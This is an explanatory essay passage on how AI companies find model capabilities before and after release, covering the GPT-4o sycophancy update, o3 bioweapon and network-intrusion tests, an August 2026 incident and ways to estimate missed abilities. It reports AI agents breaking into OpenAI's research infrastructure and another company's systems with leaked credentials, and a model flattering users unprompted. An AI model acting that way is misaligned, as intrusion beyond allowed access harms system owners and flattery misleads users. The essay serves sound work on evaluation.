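Flattery is also a behaviour, not a capability. Earlier versions of GPT-4o could already write flattering answers when asked, and the update changed how often the model did so unprompted. Users can notice such a change in ordinary conversation, but an ability to break into computer networks may remain undiscovered until someone with the right skills tries to use it.

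### Users as testers

The case for releasing quickly is that millions of people try far more things than any test team can. At the time of the update, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If an unknown ability appears in one conversation in a million, and each user has one conversation a week, about 500 people would come across it in the first week. A team that holds 10,000 similar conversations before release would have about a 1% chance of seeing it.

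Outside researchers find real capabilities after a model is released. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been public for almost four months when Huang and Yang reported their method for getting olympiad-level proofs from it. Google could have tried the same method on older problems before release, but once other researchers had the model, they could look for useful methods too.

User reports after release are less likely to reveal dangerous abilities. Someone who finds a way to commit crimes with a model has little reason to report it, and safeguards can prevent honest users from seeing what the model can do. On a set of questions about making biological weapons, the versions of o3 without refusals scored above 20% in every category, while the launch candidates refused every question about operational planning. OpenAI's testers could therefore measure an ability that ordinary users could not see, although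 a user who got around the safeguards might still be able to use it.

Detecting some abilities also requires an elaborate test. OpenAI simulated a small online shop's network and asked o3 to break in and steal data. o3 failed on its own and with hints, but succeeded fairly reliably when OpenAI supplied part of the code for the attack. Few customers would set up such an experiment, and even specialists find it hard to interpret a result that changes this much with the amount of help.

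Finding a problem after release is safest when the company can reverse the release. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day, but it could not have undone a successful cyberattack carried out with the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw the model.

Early access can give companies some of the benefit of wider use before a public launch. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI planned to let volunteers try some models early. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the company collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. These partners cannot match 500 million users at finding rare problems, but OpenAI can choose partners with relevant skills and ask them to report what they find.

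### Underestimated cyber capabilities in 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, showed that "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models" (quoted in The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*). A group of AI agents had broken into OpenAI's research infrastructure and then into another company's production systems by combining previously unknown flaws with leaked credentials.

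This is much better evidence of an undiscovered capability than the GPT-4o update. OpenAI had tested its models for cyber abilities for years, including with specialist testers for GPT-5.5. It knew the models had these abilities but not how much they could do with them in real systems. One possible reason is that tests of a single agent on a fixed exercise do not show what many agents can do together.

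The incident also weakens the argument that a quick release is the best way to find such abilities, because OpenAI learned the extent of this ability from an accident inside the company. Either the agents used an unreleased model, which customers had no chance to test, or they used a public one whose millions of users had not made the danger clear.

The Next Web also reports that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and moved the work to other teams. This change makes it harder for outsiders to know who now decides whether a model's tests are good enough. The timing does not show that the change caused the underestimate.

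OpenAI responded to recent developments by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It used the time to secure its research environments, have testers attack them and extend its monitoring. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it did smaller runs and evaluations. These pauses, along with the delays to Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, suggest that pressure to release quickly no longer always determined the timing.

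Holding a model back longer increases hidden capability but can reduce undiscovered capability if the company uses the time to test. The reported shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is encouraging because the company found the problem in internal tests before the public got the model. But tests on a private model can still be unsafe, and staff may be using it before anyone knows what it can do.

### Counting what testers miss

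The most direct evidence would be a list, for each model, of the significant abilities people discovered only after release, along with the time and staff used to test it. If short testing is the problem, models that were tested less should have more of these discoveries. If public use is the better way to find abilities, most discoveries should come soon after release, from ordinary users or independent researchers. If they come many months later, from specialists or by accident, neither a few more weeks of the usual tests nor a quick release would have helped much.

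Comparing models by how long they were tested and what was discovered after release could mislead. Popular models get more scrutiny, and companies may test the most dangerous models longest, which could make long testing look harmful. Researchers also invent better tools after a release, so the original testers may not have been able to find an ability discovered later. A fairer comparison would count only abilities that testers could have found with the tools available at launch, and would compare models after the same number of months in public use.

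To show how shorter testing affects results, companies would have to publish when testing started, which version they tested and how many people worked on it. British lawmakers asked Google for some of this information, including the names of outside testers and exact testing timelines. It would be even more informative for a company to give one outside team a week with a model and a similar team four weeks, then compare what they find.

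Comparing the findings of two teams that work separately can help estimate how much both have missed. Biologists count fish the same way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose a company's own testers find 20 significant abilities, an outside team finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The outside team found half of the abilities on the company's list, so it probably found about half of all that exist, which makes the total about 30. Together the teams found 25, leaving about five undiscovered. The real number is likely to be higher, because both teams tend to find the abilities that are easiest to detect.
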